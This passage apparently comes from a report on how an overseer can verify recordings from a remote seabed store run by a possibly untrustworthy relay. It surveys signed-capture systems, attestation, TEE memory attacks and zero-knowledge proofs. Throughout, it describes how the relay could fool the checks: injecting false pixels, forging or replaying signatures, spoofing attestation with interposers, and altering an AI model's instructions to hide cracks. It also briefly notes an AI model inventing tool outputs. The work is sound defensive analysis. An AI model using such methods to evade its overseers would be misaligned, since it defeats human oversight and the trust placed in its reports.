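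The timestamp problem matters most for an overseer. The time-stamping authority certifies the camera's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so anyone can remove the timestamp and attach another. An honest authority's timestamp proves only that the signature existed by that time. A relay could therefore get a new timestamp in March for a genuine picture from January. Validators would display the March date without warning that it may not be the original.

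The overseer can prevent this with a nonce, a random number used only once. C2PA allows custom assertions, so a suitable camera could include the overseer's nonce among the assertions it signs.

Credentials can also become unverifiable with age. C2PA intends a credential with a trusted timestamp to remain verifiable indefinitely, but Golaszewski and colleagues show a picture from an Arizona state pilot program that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. They blame such failures partly on expired certificates. Whoever oversees a long-lived store of pictures should validate each one on arrival and keep the result.

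### Apple Reference Image

Apple (2026) describes a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max that produces a second, unalterable version of a photograph. Users must turn it on, and it works only with the main camera. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the process begins in the factory. Gregory has worked on trusted-capture tools for human rights groups for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

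1. Each image sensor generates its own pair of keys when it first starts up on the production line. The private key never leaves the sensor, and Apple certifies the public one. A factory record also links the sensor to the phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave.
2. When the user selects the mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state. It signs the raw pixel values immediately after capture, before the operating system receives them, and its own firmware can't change them.
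3. The Secure Enclave signs the few values that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom and the focal length.
4. The phone adds two timestamps, one from before the capture and one from after it.
5. The phone stores all of this as a "digital negative".
6. If the user chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of secured servers. These check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. They then turn the raw values into a viewable picture by filling in the colours, adjusting the brightness range and compressing the file.
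7. Apple's signing service signs the finished picture.

The two timestamps bound the time of capture. The phone collects a signed token from Apple's time service about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this token together with the pixels, which shows, as with a nonce, that the signature is more recent than the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second timestamp, which shows that the picture existed by then. If the token dates from 9:00 and the second timestamp from 9:16, the sensor took the picture between those times.

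A relay that controls the network connection can widen this window but can't make it exclude the actual capture time. Suppose the relay photographs cask 412 in January and delays the second timestamp until March. The window then runs from January to March, which is accurate but suspiciously wide. The overseer can reject any window longer than a day. If the first token can't be verified, Apple starts the window at March 31, 2026, according to Rechsteiner, because the feature did not exist before then.

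The cloud servers also run a neural network that scores whether the raw data has the physical characteristics of a real Apple sensor. Apple keeps the details private so that forgers can't design around them, which Gregory considers defensible. Apple can revoke a single picture, or all of a sensor's pictures if they drift too far from what the hardware should produce. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that the revocation service keeps a private record of which sensor took which picture, and that viewing devices check a locally stored list.

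A valid reference image proves that the main sensor of a genuine iPhone 18 Pro or Pro Max recorded the pixels within the stated window and that Apple's servers rendered them. This depends on the sensor key staying secret, Apple's time service reporting the correct time, and the servers running the software Apple says they run. The next section covers the last assumption. At the store, the reference image would expose a filter that removes the crack along with the silt, because the reference would still show the crack. It would not help with glare, which the sensor also records.

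The finished image also doesn't show which phone took it. Apple designed it this way to protect photographers in dangerous places. An outsider can't tell whether two reference images came from the same device. But the overseer needs to know that the picture came from camera 7 at the store and not from an identical camera pointed at a model in a warehouse. The undeveloped negative is more useful for this because it still carries the individual sensor's signature.

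### Signing early and relying on one company

| | C2PA Content Credentials | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera signs | A hash of the file and statements about it | Raw pixel values |
| Where it signs | Wherever the maker puts the signing step | Inside the image sensor |
| Whose signature the viewer checks | The camera's or the editing program's | Apple's |
| Evidence of time | Optional timestamp: no later than *t* | Window with a start and an end |
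| Which camera took the picture | The certificate can show it | Hidden from viewers |
| Revocation | By certificate, with optional checking | By picture or by sensor, checked on the viewing device |
| Kinds of file | Images, video, audio, documents | Still photographs |

Apple's main criticism of systems based on C2PA is that they sign too late. A modern camera heavily processes the sensor's output to produce a picture, and earlier systems signed only after that processing. Anyone who can feed in false pixels or take over the operating system can get a false picture signed.

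This criticism is fair for many products, but the Content Credential format doesn't require late signing. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) proposes a camera that protects pixels as soon as they leave the sensor, signs the picture inside secure hardware, and produces an ordinary Content Credential. Apple also objects that C2PA can tie a picture to a public identity. C2PA's core specification doesn't require a person's name, though a certificate may still identify a device. Identifying the device can endanger a war photographer, but the overseer of the casks needs that information.

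Critics of Apple's design mostly object to how much depends on Apple. The company certifies the sensors, runs the time service, develops the pictures, signs them and decides which ones to revoke. One reader of Schneier's blog complained that Apple, rather than the photographer, now vouches for an image, and another asked why Apple hadn't used the open standard. *The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026), published some months earlier, argues more generally against company-controlled verification because commercial incentives may conflict with the public interest. It proposes that press-freedom and fact-checking organizations keep the authentication records on a shared ledger.

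Depending on a strong outside party is partly an advantage for the overseer, because the relay doesn't control Apple. But it also limits where the feature can be used. At launch, Apple did not offer it in China, and iPhones in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026).

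Revocation could also be used to discredit real evidence. Another of Schneier's readers worried that someone could compromise a journalist's phone on purpose, so that Apple would invalidate all the evidence on it. Similarly, if camera 7 had recorded a crack, a relay could feed the camera obvious fakes until the overseer no longer trusted anything the camera had ever produced.

The store would do best to combine the two designs. Its cameras should sign raw pixels inside the sensor, as Apple's do, and the overseer should hold the list of public keys and check the signatures directly, as C2PA's private lists allow. The overseer doesn't need anonymity, so no company needs to replace the camera's signature with its own. The overseer can also develop the raw pixels on their own computer, but they would still have to trust whoever made the sensors.

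### False pixels behind the lens

In most phones and cameras, the sensor sends its pixels to a separate processor over a standard link that has no encryption or authentication. Someone who can open the device can disconnect the sensor and feed in a prepared video instead, using adapters that Jang notes are openly on sale. The processor can't detect the substitution, so the camera puts a valid signature on video that its sensor never captured.

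C2PA's security guidance lists this attack. It requires physical access and some skill, so it may be a small risk for a newspaper that trusts its photographers. But the relay at the store has robots and tools it could use to carry out the attack, and months without visitors in which to do it.

One remedy is to authenticate the link between the sensor and the processor. The MIPI Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for connections inside devices, developed a framework for this, mainly for cars. The sensor and the processor first prove their identities to each other. The sensor then uses a shared key to compute a short code, which it adds to the data it sends, and the processor rejects any data with the wrong code. Jang's similar design also numbers the frames, so that an old frame can't pass as a new one.

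These codes let the processor check a reading, but the overseer can rely on them only by trusting the processor too, because anyone who holds the shared key can compute a valid code. A signature made inside the sensor avoids this, since only the sensor has the private key and anyone can check the signature. To pass off a false reading, the relay would have to attack the sensor itself or place a false scene in front of it, such as a picture on a screen.

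### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on August 27, 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* describes what followed.

The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. The camera accepted a raw file from a different camera, one without a certificate, as one of the shots, and signed the combined picture as its own. Horshack later encoded an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane in Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign that too.

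The camera was supposed to sign only what its own sensor had just recorded, but one of its ordinary functions broke that rule. No key leaked, and nobody broke any cryptography. Nonces depend on the same rule. Any function that loads, merges or edits files could be used to break it, which is a good reason to give the cameras at the store as few functions as possible.

Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the feature. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon told users the credentials on their existing pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. This applied to genuine pictures too, because nothing in their signatures distinguished them from the forgeries.

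The suspension blocked new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing with it until the owner next connected to Nikon's online service. Validation tools also didn't check for revocation by default, so the forged pictures continued to pass. When Horshack forced the check, the pictures failed. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tested one of them with two validators. Adobe's reported the signature as valid and the other reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

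Revocation therefore works only if somebody discovers the problem, the issuer revokes the certificate, and the validator checks for the revocation. Horshack was a curious owner who published what he found, but at the store only the relay has daily access to the cameras. The overseer could keep an identical camera on land and pay people to attack it. This would reveal design flaws, but not physical tampering with the cameras on the seabed.

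### Keys taken out of cameras

A relay that has a copy of the camera's private key can sign images itself, without tricking the camera. Jang cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted private signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras and so compromised the makers' whole authentication systems. The designers had assumed that no one would extract a key stored in the camera's software.

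Newer designs keep the key in a chip built to resist extraction, which makes theft more expensive but not impossible. Ryan's threat model assumes, without measuring it, that extracting the secrets from a certified chip costs more than $100,000 per camera and requires equipment such as a focused-ion-beam microscope. That figure may be reassuring for news photographs, but the overseer should compare it with the value of a false report about 1,000 casks. A relay on the seabed probably has no access to such a microscope, unless someone on land is helping it or it can ship a camera out on the pretext of repair.

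The damage also depends on how many devices share a key. If an entire product line shares one key, a leak exposes every camera. If each sensor has its own key, as in Apple's design, a thief who steals one key can imitate only that sensor, and the overseer can revoke that key and keep the rest. At the store, the cameras should have separate keys, and important casks should appear in pictures from more than one camera.

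If the overseer knows roughly when the theft happened, they can still trust some older pictures. C2PA's guidance allows revocation to apply only to signatures made after a certain time. A thief can't get an honest time-stamping authority to backdate a timestamp, so a signature with a timestamp from before the theft must have been made before the theft.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

These attacks all bypass the mathematics of the signature. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are in the mathematics itself, so correcting a faulty program won't remove them. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, which means someone else could have found them earlier. Both companies have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner. They have restricted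 access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

They named no algorithms, so the announcement isn't evidence that any particular camera's signatures are broken, but it does give camera makers a reason to hurry. Three days earlier, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had joined the two AI companies in supporting US government guidance to move to the post-quantum standards as soon as possible, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

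A relay that had stolen a key could imitate one camera until the overseer revoked that key, but a relay that could compute valid signatures from public keys alone could imitate every camera that used the weak algorithm. Replacing the keys with new ones of the same type would not stop it. It could generate pictures of 1,000 intact casks and sign each one together with the nonce the overseer had sent that morning. If the certificate issuer and the time service used the same algorithm, the relay could also invent a new camera and choose the dates. A real picture of a crack would also be less convincing, since anyone could say that it was forged.

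Post-quantum signatures, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, rely on different mathematical problems, which the companies say don't share these weaknesses. Support in cameras is uneven. The C2PA specification permits RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 signatures, none of which is post-quantum. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards, once common cryptographic software supports it reliably. Apple already signs finished reference images with both RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, according to Rechsteiner. A forger has to break both signatures as long as the checking software requires both.

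The final signature protects only the finished picture, though. If a forger could imitate the signatures of a sensor and its Secure Enclave, they could submit a forged negative, and Apple would add its own strong signature if the negative passed the fraud check. Every signature in the chain, including the sensor's, therefore needs to be replaced with a post-quantum one. Post-quantum signatures would still not protect against injected pixels, the Nikon flaw or a stolen key.

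### Video and other readings

Video is harder to sign than a photograph because it contains much more data and a live stream has no finished file to hash. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification added support for live video, which C2PA presents as a feature for broadcasting and streaming. A validator can separately report an invalid stream segment, an invalid session key, or an invalid "continuity method", which concerns how the segments connect. For an overseer, each signed segment also needs a number or the hash of the one before it, because otherwise the relay could drop the ten seconds in which a robot swaps the cask.

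Apple's system produces only still photographs, so the store couldn't use it for continuous footage. The MIPI framework and Jang's design both cover video, but the framework protects the stream only as far as the processor.

Readings such as temperature, pressure or radiation are much smaller than images and, in principle, easy to sign. A chip in the instrument can sign the value together with the instrument's number, a counter and the overseer's nonce. C2PA can sign a text file of readings, or carry a reading as an assertion attached to a picture, but it has no standard way to show that a number came from a particular probe. If the camera lists the water temperature among its "gathered" assertions, the signer doesn't vouch for it.

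The signature may also fail to protect readings attached to a picture. C2PA lets a maker exclude parts of a file from the hash, for example so that users can remove their location for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excludes the GPS position. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in one of the phone's pictures, and a validator accepted the file and displayed the false location. At the store, someone could similarly attach the coordinates of cask 412 to a genuine picture of cask 12. The overseer should therefore require the position to be part of the signed data.

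The link between a temperature probe and its signing chip is as vulnerable as the one between an image sensor and its processor. The probe may be just a wire whose electrical resistance changes with heat, and a robot can replace it with a fixed resistor. The chip will then sign the same reading, such as 4°C, every hour, whatever the actual temperature. Putting the chip inside the probe's sealed housing makes this harder, but the relay can still move the whole probe to a cooler spot.

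Many of the readings an overseer wants are also calculated from other measurements. A program reports "no leak detected" after combining pressure, sound and chemical data and applying a threshold. A signature on that report shows which device produced it, but not whether the threshold was so high that the program could never report a leak.

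## Proving which software handled the recording

The overseer rarely sees raw sensor values. Before a picture of cask 412 reaches them, software fills in its colours, filters out the silt, compresses it and perhaps summarizes it in a sentence. At the store, that software runs on a computer in the relay's custody. The overseer can use *remote attestation*, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a distant device, to check that the recording was handled by the approved silt filter and not a version that also removes cracks.

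### From boot to decision

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. In its architecture, called RATS, the *attester* is the device being checked. It produces *evidence*, a set of claims about its own state. A *verifier* appraises the evidence, and a *relying party* acts on the result. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce sound evidence. A *reference value provider* supplies the values to expect from acceptable software.

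At the store, the attester is the computer that processes the pictures, and its maker is the endorser. The overseer is the relying party and should also be the verifier, because a verifier that runs on the relay's machines is no check on the relay. The overseer can compute the reference values from their own copy of the approved software. The process then runs like this:

1. Measured boot. When the computer starts, code in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and stores the result where the bootloader can't alter it. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the silt filter. Each of these hashes is a *measurement*.
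2. Nonce. The overseer sends a fresh random number.
3. Evidence. A protected part of the hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that the other software can't read.
4. Appraisal. The overseer checks the signature, traces the key to the maker's endorsement, confirms the nonce and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. Decision. The overseer applies a policy, for example to accept pictures only from the current version of the filter.

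No earlier layer measures the read-only code, so the overseer has to trust the maker's account of it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be much older. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, criticize attestation as static because it conveys nothing about a program's state while it runs. If the relay exploits a bug and takes over the filter a week after the January boot, the March evidence will still contain January's clean hashes. Restarting the computer produces new measurements. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results, and the overseer could use one to limit how long such a takeover lasts.

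The store also has many devices and probably one connection to land. In the RATS architecture, a lead attester can collect signed evidence from the other devices and forward it. The main computer at the store couldn't forge the cameras' evidence without their keys, but it would also report which cameras are connected, so the overseer should compare that report with the installation records.

### Trusted execution environments

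A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that the machine's other software can't read or change, even if its administrator tries. The processor encrypts the area's memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE can also sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. Intel's SGX isolates a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others.

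Cloud customers use TEEs to process private data on machines they don't own, so their position resembles the overseer's. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists what they still have to trust: AMD itself, its firmware and the cryptography, including ECDSA P-384 for signing attestations. ECDSA P-384 is not post-quantum, so the upgrade problem for cameras applies here too.

The customer doesn't have to trust the *hypervisor*, the software that runs the virtual machines. But the company that operates the hypervisor usually also holds the hardware, and the customer still has to trust that company not to attack the hardware physically. At the store, the relay both operates the hypervisor and holds the hardware.

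### What attestation adds to a picture of cask 412

Attestation is more useful when combined with signed capture. Suppose the silt filter runs in a TEE and has its own private key, with the matching public key in the attestation evidence. The filter checks the sensor's signature on the raw picture, cleans the picture, and signs a record containing the hashes of both versions and the overseer's nonce. The overseer then knows that a program with a known measurement made the clean picture from one that camera 7 signed.

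The filter needs to sign each result because attesting the machine only at the start of a connection may not be enough. Haldar and colleagues warned in 2004 that someone could attest with one program and then communicate with another. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related problem in current systems. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. None of the seven methods they tested for tying the evidence to the connection prevented this.

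The overseer can attest an AI model in the same way, but the measurement has to cover the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its instructions and its settings as well as the program that runs it. Otherwise, someone could add "ignore hairline cracks" to the instructions without changing the measurement.

With all of that included, attestation can show that an approved model processed a given signed recording and wrote "cask 412 intact", but not that the cask is intact, because the model may miss a crack. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave values that its tool had never returned, and an attested copy would do the same. Attestation does prevent a relay from secretly using a different model or rewriting the summary afterwards, but it covers only the recordings that the relay submitted.

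### Identity and behaviour

Attestation certifies only which program is running, but a remote party wants to know whether that program follows some policy. Haldar and colleagues considered this the most serious shortcoming of attestation. "Cryptography is good at certifying entities," they write, and "not suitable for certifying behavior". The overseer has to infer the program's behaviour from its identity, and that inference is only as reliable as whatever review the program went through.

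They also pointed out that if users may install any subset of 20 patches, a program has 2²⁰ possible versions, more than a million, each with a different hash. This is less of a problem in a closed system such as a cash machine, where one party controls the software. The store is more like a cash machine than a home computer, so its list of approved versions can be short. The overseer still has to remove old versions with known flaws from the list, or the relay could reinstall one and pass the check.

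Their remedy was to have a trusted layer of software examine the program and report on its properties. They built a prototype on the kind of *language virtual machine* that runs Java programs, which can inspect a program's code before running it and monitor the program while it runs. The layer might attest, for example, that the program cannot open arbitrary network connections. The overseer would still have to trust this layer and identify it by its hash, but could then approve any program with the right properties.

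At the store, such a layer could enforce a rule that the program must write a result for every picture it receives, but not a rule that the result must be true, because that also depends on the condition of the cask.

### Two approved programs, one of which kept the photographs

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested the gap between software's identity and its behaviour on a model of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that develop reference images. Before sending data to one of these servers, a device checks the server's attestation and checks that the software's measurement appears in a *transparency log*, a public list that Apple can add to but not rewrite. Husain and Nguyen asked whether these checks rule out an approved program that secretly keeps information from the photographs.

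The researchers wrote two server programs that each resized a photograph, re-encoded it and returned it. The second also ran a single step of neural-network training in the background, on a 64×64 version of the photograph, and saved part of the result. The researchers put both programs' measurements on the log, and the client accepted both programs. For all 27 test photographs, the two programs returned byte-for-byte identical files. The client rejected the second program once it was taken off the log, so the checks were working.

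The saved data was a *gradient*, which records how much the network's error would change with a small change in each of its internal numbers. Consider a neuron that receives the pixels *x* directly. It multiplies them by its weights *W* and adds a number *b*, called the bias. For a single photograph, the gradients satisfy

gradient for *W* = (gradient for *b*) · *x*,

so dividing one by the other gives back the pixels, as long as the gradient for *b* isn't zero. If the gradient for *b* is 2 and the gradients for three weights are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, the pixels were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers recovered every 64×64 image this way, with a maximum error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per pixel. The file took up about 48 KB. Someone searching the server for stored photographs might take it for ordinary training data.

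The extra work was also hard to notice from outside. Across five repetitions, the program that kept the data was 0 to 2.1 milliseconds slower, when a typical response took about 12 milliseconds.

As Husain and Nguyen state, the experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps or learns from anyone's photographs. It didn't involve Apple's servers, where outsiders can't install their own programs. The researchers approved the second program themselves, whereas Apple publishes its server software so that others can inspect it. Their servers also let the program write to disk, while Apple's design requires processing to leave no stored data. The experiment doesn't test how well Apple enforces that requirement, or whether Apple or an outside inspector would catch such a program.

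Inspection has limits. Husain and Nguyen cite Dittmar and colleagues, who found that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from the published source code to confirm that the two match. Apple may also publish some programs up to 90 days late. Even with perfect access, inspectors can't read a neural network's weights the way they read code, so a model could behave differently in rare cases without a visible instruction to do so.

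The overseer of the casks is less worried about secretly kept pictures than secretly altered ones, but the same reasoning applies. A filter could work properly on every test picture and erase cracks only when a certain mark appears in the frame. If the overseer approved the filter without finding that code, it would pass every attestation. The overseer could catch the problem by running a separately written filter on the raw pictures and comparing the results, whereas another copy of the same filter would erase the same cracks.

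### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Attestation also depends on secrets stored in the hardware staying hidden, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly extracted or bypassed them on server chips. Most of these attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and can read or change the data passing between them.

Two attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), an equipment maker, puts the cost of the interposers they used at $50 to $1,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM interposer can switch to redirecting protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls, letting them corrupt encrypted data or replay old data.

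*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first published in October 2025, on the newer DDR5 memory. The researchers built the equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack exploits the way these server chips encrypt memory *deterministically*, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled text. An attacker can therefore recognize a repeated value without being able to read it.

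When Intel's attestation software signs something, it computes a small table of values, then looks up entries according to successive bits of its secret key. The researchers recorded the scrambled table during a single signing operation and recovered the key a few bits at a time by matching each lookup to an entry. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report, even though the machine the key came from had passed as fully up to date. They also ran programs without protection on a graphics processor and passed NVIDIA's attestation with a valid attestation borrowed from another computer. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

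*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses $159 in parts. The attack board makes the memory discard selected writes and suppresses the error signal, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were current. The encryption can't detect this because it omits a freshness check in order to cover the large memories of cloud servers (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

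On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to let their own virtual machine access protected memory. They then replaced the virtual machine's recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted program, and Intel's firmware signed a valid report containing the false measurement. A relay that did this at the store could run an altered silt filter, and the overseer would still see the approved hash, today's nonce and a genuine signature. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to the machine to install the board.

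XCA's *Mior* (2026) is a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that requires no physical access to the machine. It redirects writes by the chip's security processor from memory to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but important protections are never in place. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products aren't meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position on such attacks unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes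 that the fix requires hardware changes, though it notes that machines in guarded data centres are better protected.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre. At the store, though, the party the overseer is checking also guards the machine. The relay can already reach the computers and may administer their software. It probably couldn't make an interposer on the seabed, but the DDRop designs are public, and the board is small enough to arrive with spare parts.

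One response is to check where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation report doesn't show the machine's location, so a dishonest operator can run the approved software on hardware at home. It proposes matching each report with a second one, signed by the cloud provider, to confirm that the machine is in the provider's data centre. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which users accept only specific processors they know are in secure places.

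Proving that a computer is at the seabed store would only confirm that the relay has custody of it. Location checks help if the processing moves elsewhere. The cameras could sign the raw recordings at the store, and an attested machine in a data centre on land, run by somebody independent of the relay, could filter and summarize them. The relay would then need an accomplice in the data centre to tamper with the processing.

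### Zero-knowledge proofs of cropping and filtering

Moving the processing to land requires a connection fast enough to send the raw recordings. If the store has to shrink or crop its pictures before sending them, a *zero-knowledge proof* could remove the need to trust the computer that does it. Such a proof shows that a mathematical statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

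For a picture, the statement would be that there is a raw picture *R* with a valid signature from camera 7, and that applying the declared operation *T* to *R* gives the picture *J*. The overseer receives *J*, *T* and the proof, and does not need *R*.

To make the proof, the computer first writes the statement as equations. For a crop that starts at row *a* and column *b*, each pixel must satisfy *J*[*i*, *j*] = *R*[*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*]. For a picture shrunk to half its width and height, each new pixel must equal the average of four old ones, with a rule for rounding. Checking the camera's signature adds many more equations.

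Many proof systems then encode the equations as polynomials that match only if every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less agree at no more than *d* points, so testing them at one random point almost always exposes a false claim. If *d* is a billion and there are 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance that a false claim passes is less than 1 in 10²⁹. The prover has to commit to the polynomials before learning which point the test will use.

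The main drawback is how much computation the proof takes. The signature covers the whole raw picture, so the proof has to account for every pixel, even if the crop keeps only one corner. Husain and Nguyen consider efficient proofs for image processing and neural networks still computationally demanding. Ordinary processing is fast by comparison, and their baseline program handled a 33-megapixel photograph in 0.41 seconds.

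The store can wait longer for a proof than a phone user would. If it photographs each of 1,000 casks once every 30 days, a single machine could spend about 43 minutes on the proof for each picture. Proofs are most promising for cropping and resizing, which involve simple arithmetic. Proving that a large AI model wrote a particular summary would take far more computation, and the summary could still be wrong.

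The overseer has three ways to check how a computer processed a signed picture, and each leaves different things to trust besides the camera:

| Method | What the overseer receives | What the overseer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the processing | The raw picture | Their own computer and software |
| Attestation | The processed picture and signed evidence | The chip maker, the approved program, and the hardware's resistance to whoever holds it |
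| Zero-knowledge proof | The processed picture and the proof | The equations, the checking software and the mathematics of the proof system |

An overseer who can get the raw picture should repeat the processing. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful where the connection is slow or the raw picture is secret, as it might be in a sealed laboratory. With the proof, the overseer doesn't have to trust the chip maker or the relay's computer, so an interposer in that computer could delay a proof but not make a false one pass.

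The proof hides the raw picture only from the people who receive the proof. Whoever makes the proof needs the raw picture, so a cloud server that made proofs for photographers could still keep copies, like the program in Husain and Nguyen's experiment.

The proof also can't show that the declared operation was sensible. If the relay crops out the crack in cask 412, it can still prove that it only cropped the picture. The overseer should therefore agree on the permitted operations in advance and, for a crop, require the coordinates and the size of the original frame.

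## Seals, tamper-evident instruments and inspection visits

The attacks on attestation work because the party under suspicion has custody of the computer. Arms control has dealt with the same problem for much longer. Under some agreements, one party's instruments stay in another country for years, in the care of people who may want them to miss something.

### Seismic readings that both sides could trust

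An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so a country can use seismometers to check whether a rival is keeping to a limit on nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons. Seismometers inside the rival's territory can pick up weaker signals than distant ones, but the rival can also tamper with them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, describes the usual working assumption that each side would cheat if it were confident enough of not being caught.

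The *host* is the country where the instrument is located, and the *monitor* is the country that wants the readings. The monitor worries that the host will alter the readings, or replay a recording of a quiet day during a test. If a closed box sends an encrypted stream abroad, the host cannot tell whether the stream contains only ground vibrations, so it worries that the instrument is a cover for spying. The host will therefore insist on reading everything the box sends, which rules out encryption.

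The monitor doesn't need to keep the readings secret from the host, which may as well know how much its own ground shook. The monitor only needs to know that each reading is authentic and recent. The instrument can therefore send each reading unencrypted, with the time and a signature made inside the sealed package, so the host can read it but can't change it without detection.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this for nearly two decades. Its mathematician Gustavus Simmons described the finished scheme in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). By then he was also concerned that the monitor might forge data. A monitor that built the instrument and kept a copy of its key could forge a record of a 200-kiloton explosion and accuse the host of a violation. The host would deny it, and no third country could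 tell who was lying.

Simmons's answer was to chain two or more private authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. In the two-party case, the monitor and the host each supply a signing unit, and a reading counts only if it carries both signatures. Neither can forge the other's signature. The host also can't discredit an embarrassing reading by leaking its own key, because the monitor's signature remains valid. An outside arbiter can add a channel of its own. An undetectable forgery would require all the participants to act together, and none of the data has to be kept secret from any of them.

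Simmons assumes that a suitable instrument exists and that deception can occur only in the data, through forgery, modification or retransmission. That leaves out anything the host might do to the ground. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, seismic networks could identify explosions below 1 kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. A treaty can't rely on that figure, because a country may try to muffle or disguise the signal, and there are more ways to do this with smaller explosions. Both signatures on the data from a muffled explosion would still be valid. For the store, the scheme would establish who made a reading and when, but it couldn't detect a painted shell.

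### Cameras and seals at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses such instruments every day to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. Its basic method is bookkeeping. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels of checking. Inspectors count the items to see whether any are missing. They weigh the items or measure their radiation to within a few per cent, to see whether someone has removed part of the contents. They also send samples to a laboratory, which can measure to better than 1%, to detect small thefts spread over a long time. Counting would miss the painted shell in place of cask 412, but weighing should detect it.

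In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two each. Between visits it relies on *containment and surveillance*, mostly seals and cameras. An undated IAEA page lists over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

A camera has to cover the whole area of interest and take pictures at intervals much shorter than the time needed to remove anything. The agency wants at least two frames of any movement, so inspectors can see which way the object went. Camera surveillance works best in storage areas where little happens. A seabed store would otherwise suit it well, but the relay's robots are always moving among the casks, so the overseer would have to tell a theft from routine maintenance.

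The camera that the agency began introducing in 2012 keeps its sensitive parts and data in an electronically sealed core, which is *tamper-evident*, meaning that opening or altering it leaves a trace an inspector can find. Outside technicians can replace other parts without compromising the authenticity of the pictures. Because the camera uses public-key cryptography, the host state or another inspectorate can share it without extra safeguards. The handbook also lists simpler precautions, such as a battery-powered lamp, because a picture taken in the dark is useless as evidence. A laser rangefinder, still under development in 2011, was meant to counter tampering in front of the lens.

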